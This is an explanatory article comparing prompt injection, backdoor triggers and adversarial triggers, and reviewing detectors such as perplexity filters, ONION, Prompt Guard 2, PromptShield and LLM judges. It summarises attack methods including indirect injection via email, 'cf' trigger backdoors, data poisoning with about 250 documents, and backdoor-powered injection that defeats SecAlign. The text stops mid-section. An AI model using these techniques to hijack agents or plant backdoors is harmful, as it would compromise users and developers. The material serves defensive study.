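# Whether a prompt can be judged benign or poisoned, and how prompt injection, backdoor triggers and adversarial triggers differ

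## How an attack can reach a model through its prompt

Prompt injections, backdoor triggers and adversarial triggers are kinds of text that can make a language model do something its developer or user did not want. All three reach the model through its prompt, which is everything the model reads before it answers. A prompt that contains any of them is called poisoned. A detector is a program that tries to tell poisoned prompts from benign ones, and a filter is a detector that also blocks the prompts it flags.

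### One stream of text

A language model works by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). In most applications, the prompt has several authors. The developer writes standing instructions, called the system prompt, such as "You are a financial assistant. Keep your answers short." The user types a request. The software then fetches any documents, emails or web pages that seem relevant, joins all of this text end to end and gives it to the model as one long sequence of tokens.

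*Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) shows how easy it is to build an application on a language model and then break it. A developer writes an instruction to translate into French, adds the user's text below it, and sends both to GPT-3, a language model made by OpenAI. This works reasonably well as a translation service, but a user can submit text that tells the model to ignore the translation instruction and print a joke instead. Riley Goodside had posted this experiment the day before Willison's article, and GPT-3 printed the joke.

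Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in that post and compared the attack to SQL injection, an old attack on databases. In SQL injection, a program pastes a visitor's input into a database command, and the visitor types something that the database runs as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the input separately, so the database never runs the input. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note to the post calling one extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures.

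The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has since reached much the same view, writing in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that current language models enforce no security boundary between the instructions and the data in a prompt. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's explanation that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'", and its warning that prompt injection may never have a fix as complete as parameterised queries are for SQL injection.

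Developers put special markers around each stretch of text a chat model receives to show its source, such as the user or the model's own earlier reasoning. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) examined how those markers affect the model internally. The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role markers, then trained probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity) to recognise which marker a passage carried. Because the passages were the same, the probes could learn only from the markers. When a text's style pointed to one speaker and its marker to another, the style outweighed the marker. The model internally represented injected text that imitated a given speaker as that speaker's, and gave it the authority that went with that role.

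### The three attacks, and jailbreaks

A prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow an instruction the text's author had no authority to give. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's mail. One message contains, below an ordinary invoice, an instruction to forward the user's files to an outside address. The user didn't ask for this, and the sender had no authority to order it. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, named this indirect prompt injection because the attacker never talks to the model and only plants text where the model will read it. The attacker here is an outsider, and the victim is usually the user.

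Backdoor triggers need a model that somebody has already tampered with. For example, a supplier might train a free model to refuse any question containing a certain made-up word. A company that downloads the model finds nothing wrong in its tests, because the model works normally unless a prompt contains that word. The planted behaviour is the backdoor, and the word is its trigger. The attacker is whoever tampered with the training or the weights (the numbers that training sets inside a model). Somebody still has to put the word in a prompt, but that could be an accomplice or a user who types it by chance.

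An adversarial trigger exploits a weakness that nobody planted in the model. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) used automated search to find triggers for classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative. They had white-box access, meaning that they could see the model's weights and internal computation. One classifier's accuracy on positive reviews fell from 89.1% to 51.5% when they put a single four-character string of letters and punctuation in front of each review. On another classifier, three unrelated words reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, even though the researchers had barred words that express a sentiment.

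The attacker in this case is whoever runs such a search or uses its result. Wallace and colleagues looked for strings that work on any input, and found that strings tuned on one model often worked on others too. So someone using a trigger may need only black-box access, the ability to send a model queries and see its answers.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants the model to break its developer's rules. The term describes this goal more than the text used to achieve it, which might be a role-play in plain English or a string of symbols found by a search. People constantly confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, as Willison (2024) complained in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. The distinction matters because the user in the email example is the victim, so a defence that treats the user as the suspect would monitor the wrong person.

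### Where the terms come from

Altering the input is the oldest of these ideas, and two groups independently found an effective way to do it in 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 paper that went online four years later, attacked programs that detect malicious PDF files. Their attacker got malicious files through by changing the files, without touching the data used to train the program. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, fooled image classifiers with changes too small for people to see, and called the results "adversarial examples". When they added so much random noise to pictures of handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, the software still got about half of them right, but it got none of the adversarial digits right.

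*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considered an attacker who acts during training. Training a network is expensive, so many people pay someone else to do it or start from a network they have downloaded, and a dishonest supplier could give them one with hidden bad behaviour. Gu and colleagues built a street-sign classifier that lost less than 1% of its accuracy on ordinary signs but classified a stop sign with a particular sticker on it as a speed limit sign. They called the secret property that sets off the bad behaviour, here the sticker, a "backdoor trigger".

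Prompt injection is a newer attack than backdoor or adversarial triggers. Research up to early 2023 mostly assumed that the person typing the prompt was the attacker, but Greshake and colleagues dropped that assumption. They found, for instance, that when Microsoft's Bing Chat read a web page from the browser's sidebar, instructions on the page could steer it even if a human reader couldn't see them.

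The nearest thing to an official vocabulary comes from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy that NIST published in March of that year, sort attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life at which the attack takes place, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. That puts the three kinds of attack in different places:

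| Attack | Place in the NIST taxonomy | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Its own class, for generative models | Documents, web pages or other resources that the model will read |
| Backdoor | Poisoning; for generative models, a supply-chain attack | Training data, training code or the model's weights, and usually the later input as well |
| Adversarial example | Evasion, for models that classify or predict | The input to a finished model |
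| Adversarial trigger against a generative model | Direct prompting attack | Queries to the model |
| Jailbreak | Direct prompting attack | Queries to the model |

In this scheme, a direct prompting attack is one made by the system's main user. It is also a prompt injection if the user's text overrides instructions from someone the system should trust more, such as the application's designer.

The categories overlap, so one string can belong to two of them. Vassilev and colleagues describe indirect injections whose wording came from an automated search, which makes them adversarial triggers as well. They also describe backdoor words that act as a universal jailbreak on the tampered model.

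### How to score a detector

A detector typically gives each prompt a score and flags every prompt whose score exceeds a threshold. Its detection rate is the share of poisoned prompts it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of benign prompts it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so neither is very informative without the other.

Even together, a detector's detection rate and false positive rate can mislead when attacks are rare. Suppose one prompt in a thousand carries an attack, and a detector has a detection rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 prompts, 100 are poisoned, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 benign prompts, so about ten in every eleven alarms are false.

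Researchers who want to compare detectors without settling on a threshold plot the detection rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. This plot is the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, curve, and the area under it is the AUROC (NIST's glossary has it as "area under the curve"). The area has a handy meaning. If s is the detector's score, then

AUROC = P( s(random poisoned prompt) > s(random benign prompt) ),

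with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless. For example, a detector might give its highest scores to 5% of benign prompts, perhaps those containing computer code, and rank every attack just below them and above all other prompts. Its AUROC would be 0.95. But an operator who can tolerate a false positive rate of only 1% would have to set the threshold within the range of scores given to that 5%, and would catch no attacks.

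### Three questions behind one label

All of these figures rely on test prompts that someone has already labeled benign or poisoned. "Poisoned" could mean that the prompt contains an attack, that the attack works on this model, or that its author meant harm.

Willison's 2022 post quotes several working injections in order to explain them. If a user asks an assistant to summarise the post, the prompt will contain text that has hijacked at least one real model. Whether it hijacks this one depends on the model, and a good one will just report what the post is about. Willison was trying to warn people. A detector that flags the prompt is therefore right if the flag means that the prompt contains a working injection, probably wrong if it means that the injection will hijack this model, and certainly wrong if it means that Willison intended an attack.

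Some researchers explicitly choose one of the questions. *UniGuardian* (Lin, Lao and colleagues, 2025) aims to catch all three kinds of attack with one detector, and it addresses the second question, whether a hidden trigger is steering the model's behaviour. By that standard, the detector does not have to find an injection that the model ignores.

A prompt containing a backdoor trigger can be dangerous to one model and harmless to another. The made-up word that shuts down a tampered model does nothing to a clean one. If a user types the word by accident, the attack still works, but the blame lies with whoever trained the model, not the user. Harm can also occur without an attacker. Greshake and colleagues mention incidents in which a chatbot retrieved text that accidentally set off hostile replies.

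## What separates the three kinds of attack

### The same two letters in three prompts

Whether the letters "cf" in a prompt are noise or part of an attack can depend on the model. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) used "cf" as one of five triggers for BERT, a language model that developers adapt to tasks such as sorting film reviews. They chose rare words so that further training by a developer would hardly disturb the backdoor. When they added one of the five triggers to negative reviews, an untampered BERT classifier labelled 4.2% of those reviews positive. That classifier got about 7% of all reviews wrong, so the triggers probably had no effect on it. The researchers also built twelve classifiers on tampered weights, and eleven of them labelled at least 99.8% of the same reviews positive. On reviews without a trigger, those eleven were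 about as accurate as the untampered classifier.

Lin and colleagues used "cf" in two different attacks when they tested UniGuardian. For the first, they took a public set of 52,000 example instructions with answers, inserted "cf" as a trigger into 5% of the instructions, and replaced the answers to those with a refusal. They then fine-tuned an already trained model, which means they trained it further, on this set. For the second attack, they did not change the model. They inserted "cf" at a random place in school mathematics problems and injected a rule into the prompt that told the model to refuse any question containing "cf". The two refusals begin with the same words, but the first also gives guidelines and policies as the reason.

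Write f(θ, p) for the answer that a model with weights θ gives to a prompt p. Let θ₀ be clean weights, θ₁ the tampered ones, x a question and r the injected rule. When the attacks work,

f(θ₀, x + "cf") ≈ f(θ₀, x), a normal answer;

f(θ₁, x + "cf") = a refusal;

f(θ₀, r + x + "cf") = a refusal.

So the characters "cf" are poison or noise depending on the model and the rest of the prompt. A detector that reads the whole prompt could tell the third case from the first, because the third prompt contains the rule, but it could not tell the second from the first, because those prompts are identical and only the weights differ. A list of forbidden strings wouldn't help much either. Scholars write "cf." to mean "compare", and a filter that blocked it would inconvenience them without protecting anyone whose model is clean.

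The two refusals also need different repairs. Deleting the rule makes "cf" harmless again in the third case, but the second case has no rule to delete, so the owner has to fix or replace the model.

### Six points of comparison

The three kinds of attack differ on six points:

| | Prompt injection | Backdoor trigger | Adversarial trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | While people are using the application | Before the victim gets the model, then again when the trigger enters a prompt | After training: first a search, then the attack |
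| What the attacker must control | Some text that the model will read | Training data, training code or weights, and usually a later prompt | Some of the input; for the search, a model to try strings on |
| Why the text works | Its meaning | An association that somebody planted | A weakness that nobody intended |
| Who can use it | Anyone who can write an instruction and get it into the prompt | Anyone who knows the trigger, unless the backdoor demands a secret key | Anyone who has the string |
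| Whether it works on another model | Often, if the other model follows instructions | Only if the other model carries the same backdoor | Sometimes |
| What would repair it | Making the model respect the source of an instruction, or limiting what the application can do | Removing the backdoor or replacing the model | Making the model less sensitive to such strings |

The timing of an attack affects what the attacker has to know. Someone who tampers with a model must guess what the victim will do with it later, which is why Kurita and colleagues worked hard on backdoors that survive further training. An attacker who plants an instruction on a web page can wait until the application is running and watch how it behaves.

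Neil Gong's Duke University lecture, *Prompt Injection Attacks*, distinguishes adversarial examples from prompt injections by their effect on the task. An adversarial example changes only the data, so an image classifier shown an altered picture of a panda still performs its task but gets the answer wrong. A prompt injection can change the task itself, so a model asked to summarise an email containing one may stop summarising and competently do something else.

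Gong's tests on GPT-4 suggest that an injection succeeds mostly because of its plain meaning. The tests paired seven tasks the user wanted with seven the attacker wanted, and scored how likely the model was to do the attacker's task correctly. The score averaged 0.62 when the attacker just added the new task, with no disguise or persuasion, and 0.75 with the best of the five methods tested. Across ten models of that period, larger models tended to be more vulnerable, with a correlation of 0.63 between size and score. The suggested reason is that larger models are better at following instructions, including injected ones. Developers have since found ways to train models to resist injections, so the trend may not hold for newer models.

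An adversarial trigger usually has no meaning that explains its effect. Wallace and colleagues could make sense of some of the triggers they found, such as those that contained the word "because" and attacked answers to "why" questions. Their triggers for GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, were nonsense. They also asked who is responsible when a model produces something appalling in reply to an input that looks harmless. That question is easier to answer for prompt injection and backdoor triggers, because somebody wrote the instruction or planted the backdoor.

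Rewording a prompt is a rough way to tell these mechanisms apart. An injection should still work when reworded, because its effect depends on the meaning of its instructions. A backdoor that responds to one particular word should stay dormant if a synonym replaces that word. An adversarial trigger found by search is a string with no synonyms to substitute.

Adversarial triggers may transfer to other models less reliably than Wallace and colleagues' early results suggested. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) retested a 2023 claim that such triggers transfer universally. The researchers optimised triggers on three groups of open models and tried them on others, with inconsistent results. The triggers transferred particularly poorly to Llama 2, Gemma and Starling, whose developers had trained them on preferences between answers. Triggers optimised on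 models trained this way did not transfer reliably either. An attacker who downloads a trigger may therefore find that it does not work on their target model. A backdoor, by contrast, is present in every copy of the tampered weights, and Kurita and colleagues' results show that it can also survive in models that other developers build from those weights.

Blocking the exact string an attacker used is a weak defense against any of the three attacks. The attacker can replace a blocked injection with a new sentence, and may find another adversarial trigger by searching again. If a backdoor has a single trigger word, blocking that word would work, but the defender has to learn it first. For injections, Vassilev and colleagues describe the more cautious approach of designing the application on the assumption that the model will produce malicious output if malicious people can reach it. This reduces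 the damage but leaves the model as vulnerable as before.

### Planted backdoors and natural adversarial examples

Backdoor triggers and adversarial triggers are the easiest pair to confuse, because both can be small changes to an input that flip the answer. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, compared the two mathematically. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest company returns a classifier h that looks normal, and keeps a secret key k. For any application x, the company can use the key to compute a slightly altered application x′ such that

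x′ is close to x, and h(x′) = −h(x),

where the classifier's two possible answers are +1 and −1. The company could then sell applicants a service that tells them which digits to change to get their loan. This is a stronger backdoor than "cf", because it can reverse the answer to any application, in either direction.

If the classifier labeled x correctly, x′ is also an adversarial example. Goldwasser and colleagues list four ways their planted adversarial examples differ from natural ones.

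A dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor even where the training method guarantees robustness. If a method produced only classifiers with no adversarial examples, the trainer could still deliver a classifier that looks exactly like one of them but has an adversarial example for every input.

Using a backdoor also requires a secret key, whereas anybody can potentially exploit a natural weakness. Some keys are easier to discover than others. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a backdoor based on digital signatures, in which seeing backdoored inputs doesn't help an outsider make new ones. In another of their constructions, the attacker activates the backdoor by adding the key to the input, so an outsider who sees one altered input beside the original can work out the key and reuse it. Ordinary trigger words are like the second kind, since anyone who reads "cf" in a prompt and sees the refusal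 can reuse the word.

The third difference concerns audits. A client could demand proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, but training also uses random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a trainer who tampers only with those numbers can plant a backdoor and still pass the check. The client would also have to supply or verify the random numbers.

Finally, the change that activates a planted backdoor can be much smaller than a natural adversarial change. For an input of d numbers, Goldwasser and colleagues put the size of a natural adversarial change at about √d and the size of their backdoor's change at about d^ε, where ε can be any small positive number. With a million numbers and ε = 0.1, these sizes are about 1,000 and 4, leaving out constant factors. The √d comes from a general geometric argument about classifiers, so a particular classifier may well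 have closer natural adversarial examples.

All four results rest on standard cryptographic assumptions and concern classifiers that take lists of numbers, so the d^ε figure can't be used to estimate how many words a backdoor trigger for a chatbot needs. The point about audits does apply to language models, because their training also uses random numbers.

Goldwasser and colleagues also examined two repairs. One is to train the delivered model a little more in the hope of disrupting the backdoor. They proved that this can fail completely, because any neural network can be rebuilt, at about the same size, into one that gives the same answers but has a gradient of zero for every measure of error. Gradient descent changes weights in proportion to the gradient, so it would leave the rebuilt network unchanged however long it ran.

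The other repair is to average the classifier's answers over many randomly altered copies of the input. If the random changes are much larger than the attacker's change, the attacker's change has little effect on the average, whether the weakness was planted or natural. But larger random changes make the classifier less accurate, and the defender needs some idea of how big the attacker's change is.

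### How much poisoned data a backdoor needs

A proof that training ran on the agreed data also doesn't help if the data was already poisoned. Developers train language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of this text, which would be an impractical amount for a large model.

An October 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found otherwise (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). In the main comparison, every model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger models' training data included far more clean text. The researchers scattered 100,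 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data, which trained the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher for less probable text. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably worse text. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents raised perplexity by more than 200, while 100 were too few for the attack to work. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

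The number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution from additional clean text. The pattern also held for attacks that didn't produce gibberish. When they continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger switched it from English to German, success depended on the number of poisoned samples across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where a trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

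The fine-tuning experiments also support the rewording test. When Souly and colleagues used a phrase that resembled the trigger, the models nearly always behaved normally. A defender who tries phrases at random could therefore come very close to the trigger without seeing any sign of the backdoor.

The study does not establish that 250 web pages would compromise a commercial chatbot. It did not test whether backdoors survive the full training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and Souly and colleagues call earlier findings on this inconclusive. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the poisoned data had been introduced. Nobody yet knows whether the pattern holds for models with more than 13 billion parameters or for more complicated behaviour.

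Anthropic adds that the attacker's main difficulty is getting any particular page into the training data, rather than the number of documents needed, since an attacker who could guarantee one page could make it longer. Getting a page in is not always hard. Vassilev and colleagues explain that some training sets are published as lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy a listed domain and change what it serves. Publishing a cryptographic hash of each page lets developers detect such a change, but not a page that was already malicious when the list was made.

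### Attacks that are of two kinds at once

An attacker can combine a backdoor with an injection. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, planted a backdoor whose effect was to make the model follow any instruction that appeared between two copies of a trigger. If s is the user's instruction and s′ the injected one, the tampered model M behaves like this:

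M(prompt) = the response to s′, if the trigger surrounds s′;

M(prompt) = the response to s, otherwise.

The planted association makes the model follow whatever instructions the marked text contains, so the attacker doesn't have to decide in advance what the model should do. The poisoned training examples contained only harmless instructions, so an inspector looking for malicious requests would have found none.

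Chen and colleagues tested this against two of the better defences, StruQ and SecAlign. Both train a model to follow the user's instruction and ignore any that appear in the data. In one test, the injected text told the model to output the address of a phishing site. These are the success rates on Qwen2-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters:

| Attack | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
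|---|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary kinds of injection | 96–100% | 8–25% | 0–0.4% |
| Injection with a backdoor | 100% | 100% | 97.8% |

SecAlign almost completely stopped ordinary prompt injection, but adding the backdoor undid nearly all of that protection. The combined attack was less successful in some other tests. SecAlign cut its success rate to 50% on one of the three models when the injected instruction asked for an advertisement. When the instruction asked for a password that the system prompt told the model to protect, the attack succeeded 59% to 63% of the time under SecAlign.

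Attempts to remove the backdoor also had mixed results. Chen and colleagues mixed the tampered weights with clean ones, then trained the result on clean data. On Llama 3, this reduced the phishing attack's success rate to zero but left the advertising attack's at 50%. On the other two models, the advertising attack still worked more than 90% of the time. They also tried filtering improbable text out of the training data, but this failed because the poisoned examples were, on average, more probable than the clean ones.

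The attack became less effective when too few training examples were poisoned. Chen and colleagues normally poisoned 2,000 of 100,000 examples, or 2%. The phishing attack worked about as well with 500, but with 100 its success rate fell to around 70%, which StruQ reduced to around 7%. Souly and colleagues found similar numbers, with 250 documents being enough and 100 too few, although the two studies planted different behaviours at different stages of training. Chen and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed, so their experiment can't show whether success depended on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training set.

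Injections can overlap with adversarial triggers too. Some attackers write an instruction in plain language, then use automated search to find a string that makes the model more likely to follow it. The instruction works through its meaning, but the string exploits an accidental weakness in the model, so it may stop helping on a different model even if the instruction still makes sense there.

Some attacks are hard to classify even when they don't deliberately combine different kinds. Lin and colleagues added tags such as "#Disappointed" to favourable film reviews in their tests of adversarial attacks, and large models changed their classification to negative. Lin and colleagues class the tag as an adversarial perturbation. But its meaning is relevant to the question, so a human reader might also wonder whether the reviewer liked the film.

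### Kinds of attack, or parts of one

These overlaps are possible because the three terms describe different things. "Prompt injection" refers to the authority behind an instruction, "backdoor trigger" to the history of the model, and "adversarial trigger" to how somebody found the string and why it works. One attack can fit two of these descriptions, or all three. It is often clearer to describe an attack by its parts:

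| Attack | Preparation | Route into the prompt | Why it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection in plain words | None | A web page, email or other document | Meaning |
| Injection worded by search | A search for an effective string | The same | Meaning and an accidental weakness |
| The "cf" backdoor | Tampered training | Anyone who types or plants the letters | A planted association |
| Injection with a backdoor | Tampered training | Usually a document, sometimes the user | A planted association and meaning |
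| Adversarial trigger on a review | A search for an effective string | Whoever submits the review | An accidental weakness |

Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy lists some classes of attack more than once because the same technique can serve several goals.

Lin and colleagues go the other way and put all three into a single category, "prompt trigger attacks". Their argument is that each attack adds something to the prompt that moves the model's answer towards what the attacker wants. In their notation, t is the added text, θ the model's weights, and L a measure of how far the answer is from the attacker's target. All three attacks make L small. They differ in what the attacker can adjust:

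- in a prompt injection, the text t;
- in a backdoor attack, the weights θ, so that a chosen t works;
- in an adversarial attack, the text t, but only within a size limit, ‖t‖ ≤ ε.

This is a reasonable basis for a detector that monitors the model's reactions, since such a detector doesn't require information about how the attacker prepared. But on this account, injections and adversarial triggers differ only in the size limit, and the formula doesn't represent authority. A user who asks for a summary and then adds "never mind, tell me a joke instead" also changes the model's answer completely with a few words. Unlike an outsider who puts the same words in an email, the user is entitled to do that.

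## The view that the text gives the attack away

Many detectors classify a prompt by its text alone, without information about who wrote an instruction, whether the user wanted it, or whether somebody has tampered with the model. Their developers argue that detectors often don't need this information, because most attacks can be recognized from the text.

Attackers reuse wording that works. Many injections, for instance, pose as a message from the developer or tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, tried 200 injections based on known techniques on four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and between 43% and 59% of them worked. Few attackers need to invent new techniques while old ones succeed that often.

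Text detectors are also cheap and easy to install. They check text before it reaches the model and need no access to its weights, so a company that rents its model can still use one. When a new attack appears, the developer can retrain the detector without changing the model. A detector can be worth having even if it misses some attacks, because it leaves fewer for the other defences to handle.

### Perplexity

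Souly and colleagues used perplexity to recognise gibberish in a model's output. A detector can apply the same measure to a prompt. For a text of n tokens w₁ to wₙ, the survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) gives it as

PPL = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) ),

where P is the probability that a language model assigns to each token given the ones before it. If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. The detector flags any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold.

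Checking the text works well on adversarial triggers that look like gibberish. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) used GPT-2 to score about 1,400 prompts made by automated search, and nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. But some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were very short. Code, mathematics, misspellings and languages other than English also raised the score. A classifier that used both perplexity and length did much better, catching 355 of the 359 machine-made attacks in the test set, but it caught none of the 23 jailbreaks written by people.

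An average over a whole prompt can also hide a short attack. Suppose a document of 980 ordinary tokens has a perplexity of 20, and an attacker adds 20 tokens of gibberish with a perplexity of about 3,000. The perplexity of the whole text rises only to about 22. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) therefore also tested a filter that scores the text in windows of ten tokens and flags a prompt if any window's perplexity is too high. Both filters caught at least 99% of the machine-made attacks on all five models tested. But the whole-prompt filter also flagged 6.3% of harmless instructions, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. Jain and colleagues considered these rates too high to justify blocking every flagged prompt, and suggested sending flagged prompts to other defences instead.

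Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, adapted perplexity to find backdoor triggers. Their method takes a sentence and measures its perplexity, p₀. It then deletes each word in turn and measures the perplexity of what remains, pᵢ. The suspicion score of word i is

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ.

In the sentence "I really love cf this 3D movie", deleting "cf" makes the rest much easier to predict, so "cf" gets a high score. ONION deletes every word that scores above a threshold and passes the remaining text to the model, so it can remove a trigger without blocking the prompt.

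Across five backdoor attacks, ONION reduced the success rate by 56 percentage points on average and lowered the models' accuracy on clean text by only about one point. In one test on film reviews, it found 76% of the trigger words, but 44% of the words it removed from poisoned reviews were not triggers. Most of these were rare words, and removing them seldom changed the classifier's answer. Such deletions might do more harm in a chatbot, where losing an unusual name or a line of code could ruin the request.

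Fluent triggers escape both methods because perplexity measures how predictable the wording is, which need not be related to its effect on a model. If the trigger is a complete, natural sentence, every word fits its neighbours, and deleting one may even make the text less predictable. When Qi and colleagues tested such a trigger, ONION reduced its success rate by about 38 points on average. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) describes backdoors that respond to a particular sentence structure. These have no odd word to remove, and ONION performs poorly against them.

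Most prompt injections are fluent too, since they work through their meaning. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found in tests on Google's Gemini models that a perplexity threshold worked extremely well against an attack made of unreadable tokens and poorly against one written in readable language. The check can require almost no extra computation, because a model computes the necessary probabilities anyway.

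### Classifiers trained on labelled prompts

A classifier can learn the wording of fluent attacks from examples. Developers collect benign and poisoned prompts, label them, and fine-tune a small language model to give the poisoned ones higher scores.

Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a widely available classifier of this kind, labels a piece of text "benign" or "malicious". Its model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, defines "malicious" text as text that contains an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions, whether or not the attempt is harmful or likely to succeed. So the label concerns only the first of the three questions that "poisoned" can raise, whether the prompt contains an attack.

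Meta trained the classifier on web text, ordinary requests, known injections and jailbreaks, and attacks found in tests of the previous version. It also added a penalty to the training objective, meant to stop the classifier from fitting its benign examples too closely. On Meta's private test of English jailbreaks, the new version raised the AUROC only from 0.987 to 0.998, but it raised the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate from 21.2% to 97.5%. A smaller model of the new version detected 88.7% at the same false positive rate and took 19 milliseconds to check 512 tokens on a data-centre chip, compared with 92 milliseconds for the larger one.

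Prompt Guard 2 can process at most 512 tokens at once, so Meta recommends splitting longer texts and checking the pieces in parallel. Checking more pieces could make a false alarm more likely. If each piece had a 1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, a harmless document of 20 pieces would have an 18% chance of at least one.

Jacob and colleagues designed PromptShield to limit false alarms. They divided prompts into two groups. The first is conversation, in which people type directly to a chatbot. They treated all of it as benign because users are unlikely to inject instructions against themselves. The second is text that applications assemble from a developer's instructions and outside data, which is where injections occur. They also removed toxic conversations from their data so that the classifier would not confuse jailbreaks with injections.

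An application's developer could run a detector on the second group alone, but a company that serves a model to everyone has to check both. A detector trained without ordinary conversations is more likely to flag them. When Jacob and colleagues left conversations out of the training data, the false positive rate on conversations rose from 0.06% to 0.32% at their strictest threshold.

They trained the main version, based on the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1, on 20,000 prompts, about half of them injections. The test used about 24,000 prompts from other datasets. Even the stock phrases that introduced the injected instructions were different, so memorising phrases would not have helped. Here are the results for PromptShield and two earlier detectors, including the first version of Prompt Guard:

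| Detector | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false positives | Detection rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield, 8 billion parameters | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% |
| PromptShield, 184 million parameters | 0.976 | 43.2% | 31.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% |

The smaller PromptShield has the same size and base model as InjecGuard, so the better training data probably accounts for much of its advantage. The amount of data also mattered. With 1,000 training examples instead of 20,000, the large version caught 62.0% of injections at a 1% false positive rate.

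These figures probably overstate performance somewhat. Jacob and colleagues chose each threshold using the test data, and acknowledge that they should have used separate data. They also left out injections produced by automated search, because those take a lot of computation to make. Detection rates can vary widely between tests. Meta, for example, had reported that Prompt Guard 1 caught 71% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate.

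### A language model as judge

Instead of training a classifier, a developer can ask a general-purpose language model whether a text contains an injection. In *PromptArmor* (2025), this model also extracts any injected instruction it finds, and the software removes that instruction before passing the rest of the text to the main model.

A judge of this kind can compare an instruction with the user's request. If the user wants a summary of a hotel review and the review contains an instruction to send an email, the instruction doesn't match the request, however politely it is worded. The judge may therefore catch an attack that resembles nothing in a classifier's training data. It still relies on the text, because the user's request is part of the prompt.

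*PromptSleuth* (2025), which proposes a rival method, tested PromptArmor on increasingly difficult attacks. On one set, PromptArmor missed 3.7% of attacks and flagged 0.67% of benign prompts. It missed 12% of attacks on a harder set, and on one harder still it missed 35% and flagged 12% of benign prompts. A judge also costs more than a small classifier because each check is another request to a large model.

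In principle, the three methods could catch the following:

| Method | Prompt injection | Backdoor trigger | Adversarial trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Few, since most are fluent | Rare words in odd places | Gibberish |
| Trained classifier | Wording similar to its training examples | Triggers that the defender already knows | Strings similar to its training examples |
| Language model as judge | Instructions that don't fit the user's task | Text that looks out of place | Text that looks out of place |

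Backdoors are the weak spot of all three, because an attacker who tampers with a model can choose an ordinary phrase as the trigger.

### Why false alarms outnumber attacks

Jacob and colleagues concentrated on very low false positive rates because attacks are rare. If π is the share of prompts that are poisoned, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then the share of flags that are correct is

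πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Suppose that 100 prompts in a million are poisoned, and a detector catches 90% of them with a false positive rate of 1%. It finds 90 attacks but flags about 10,000 benign prompts, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would flag about 1,000 benign prompts, and about 8% of its flags would be correct.

In practice, a stricter threshold also catches fewer attacks. This is what PromptShield's measured rates would mean for the same million prompts:

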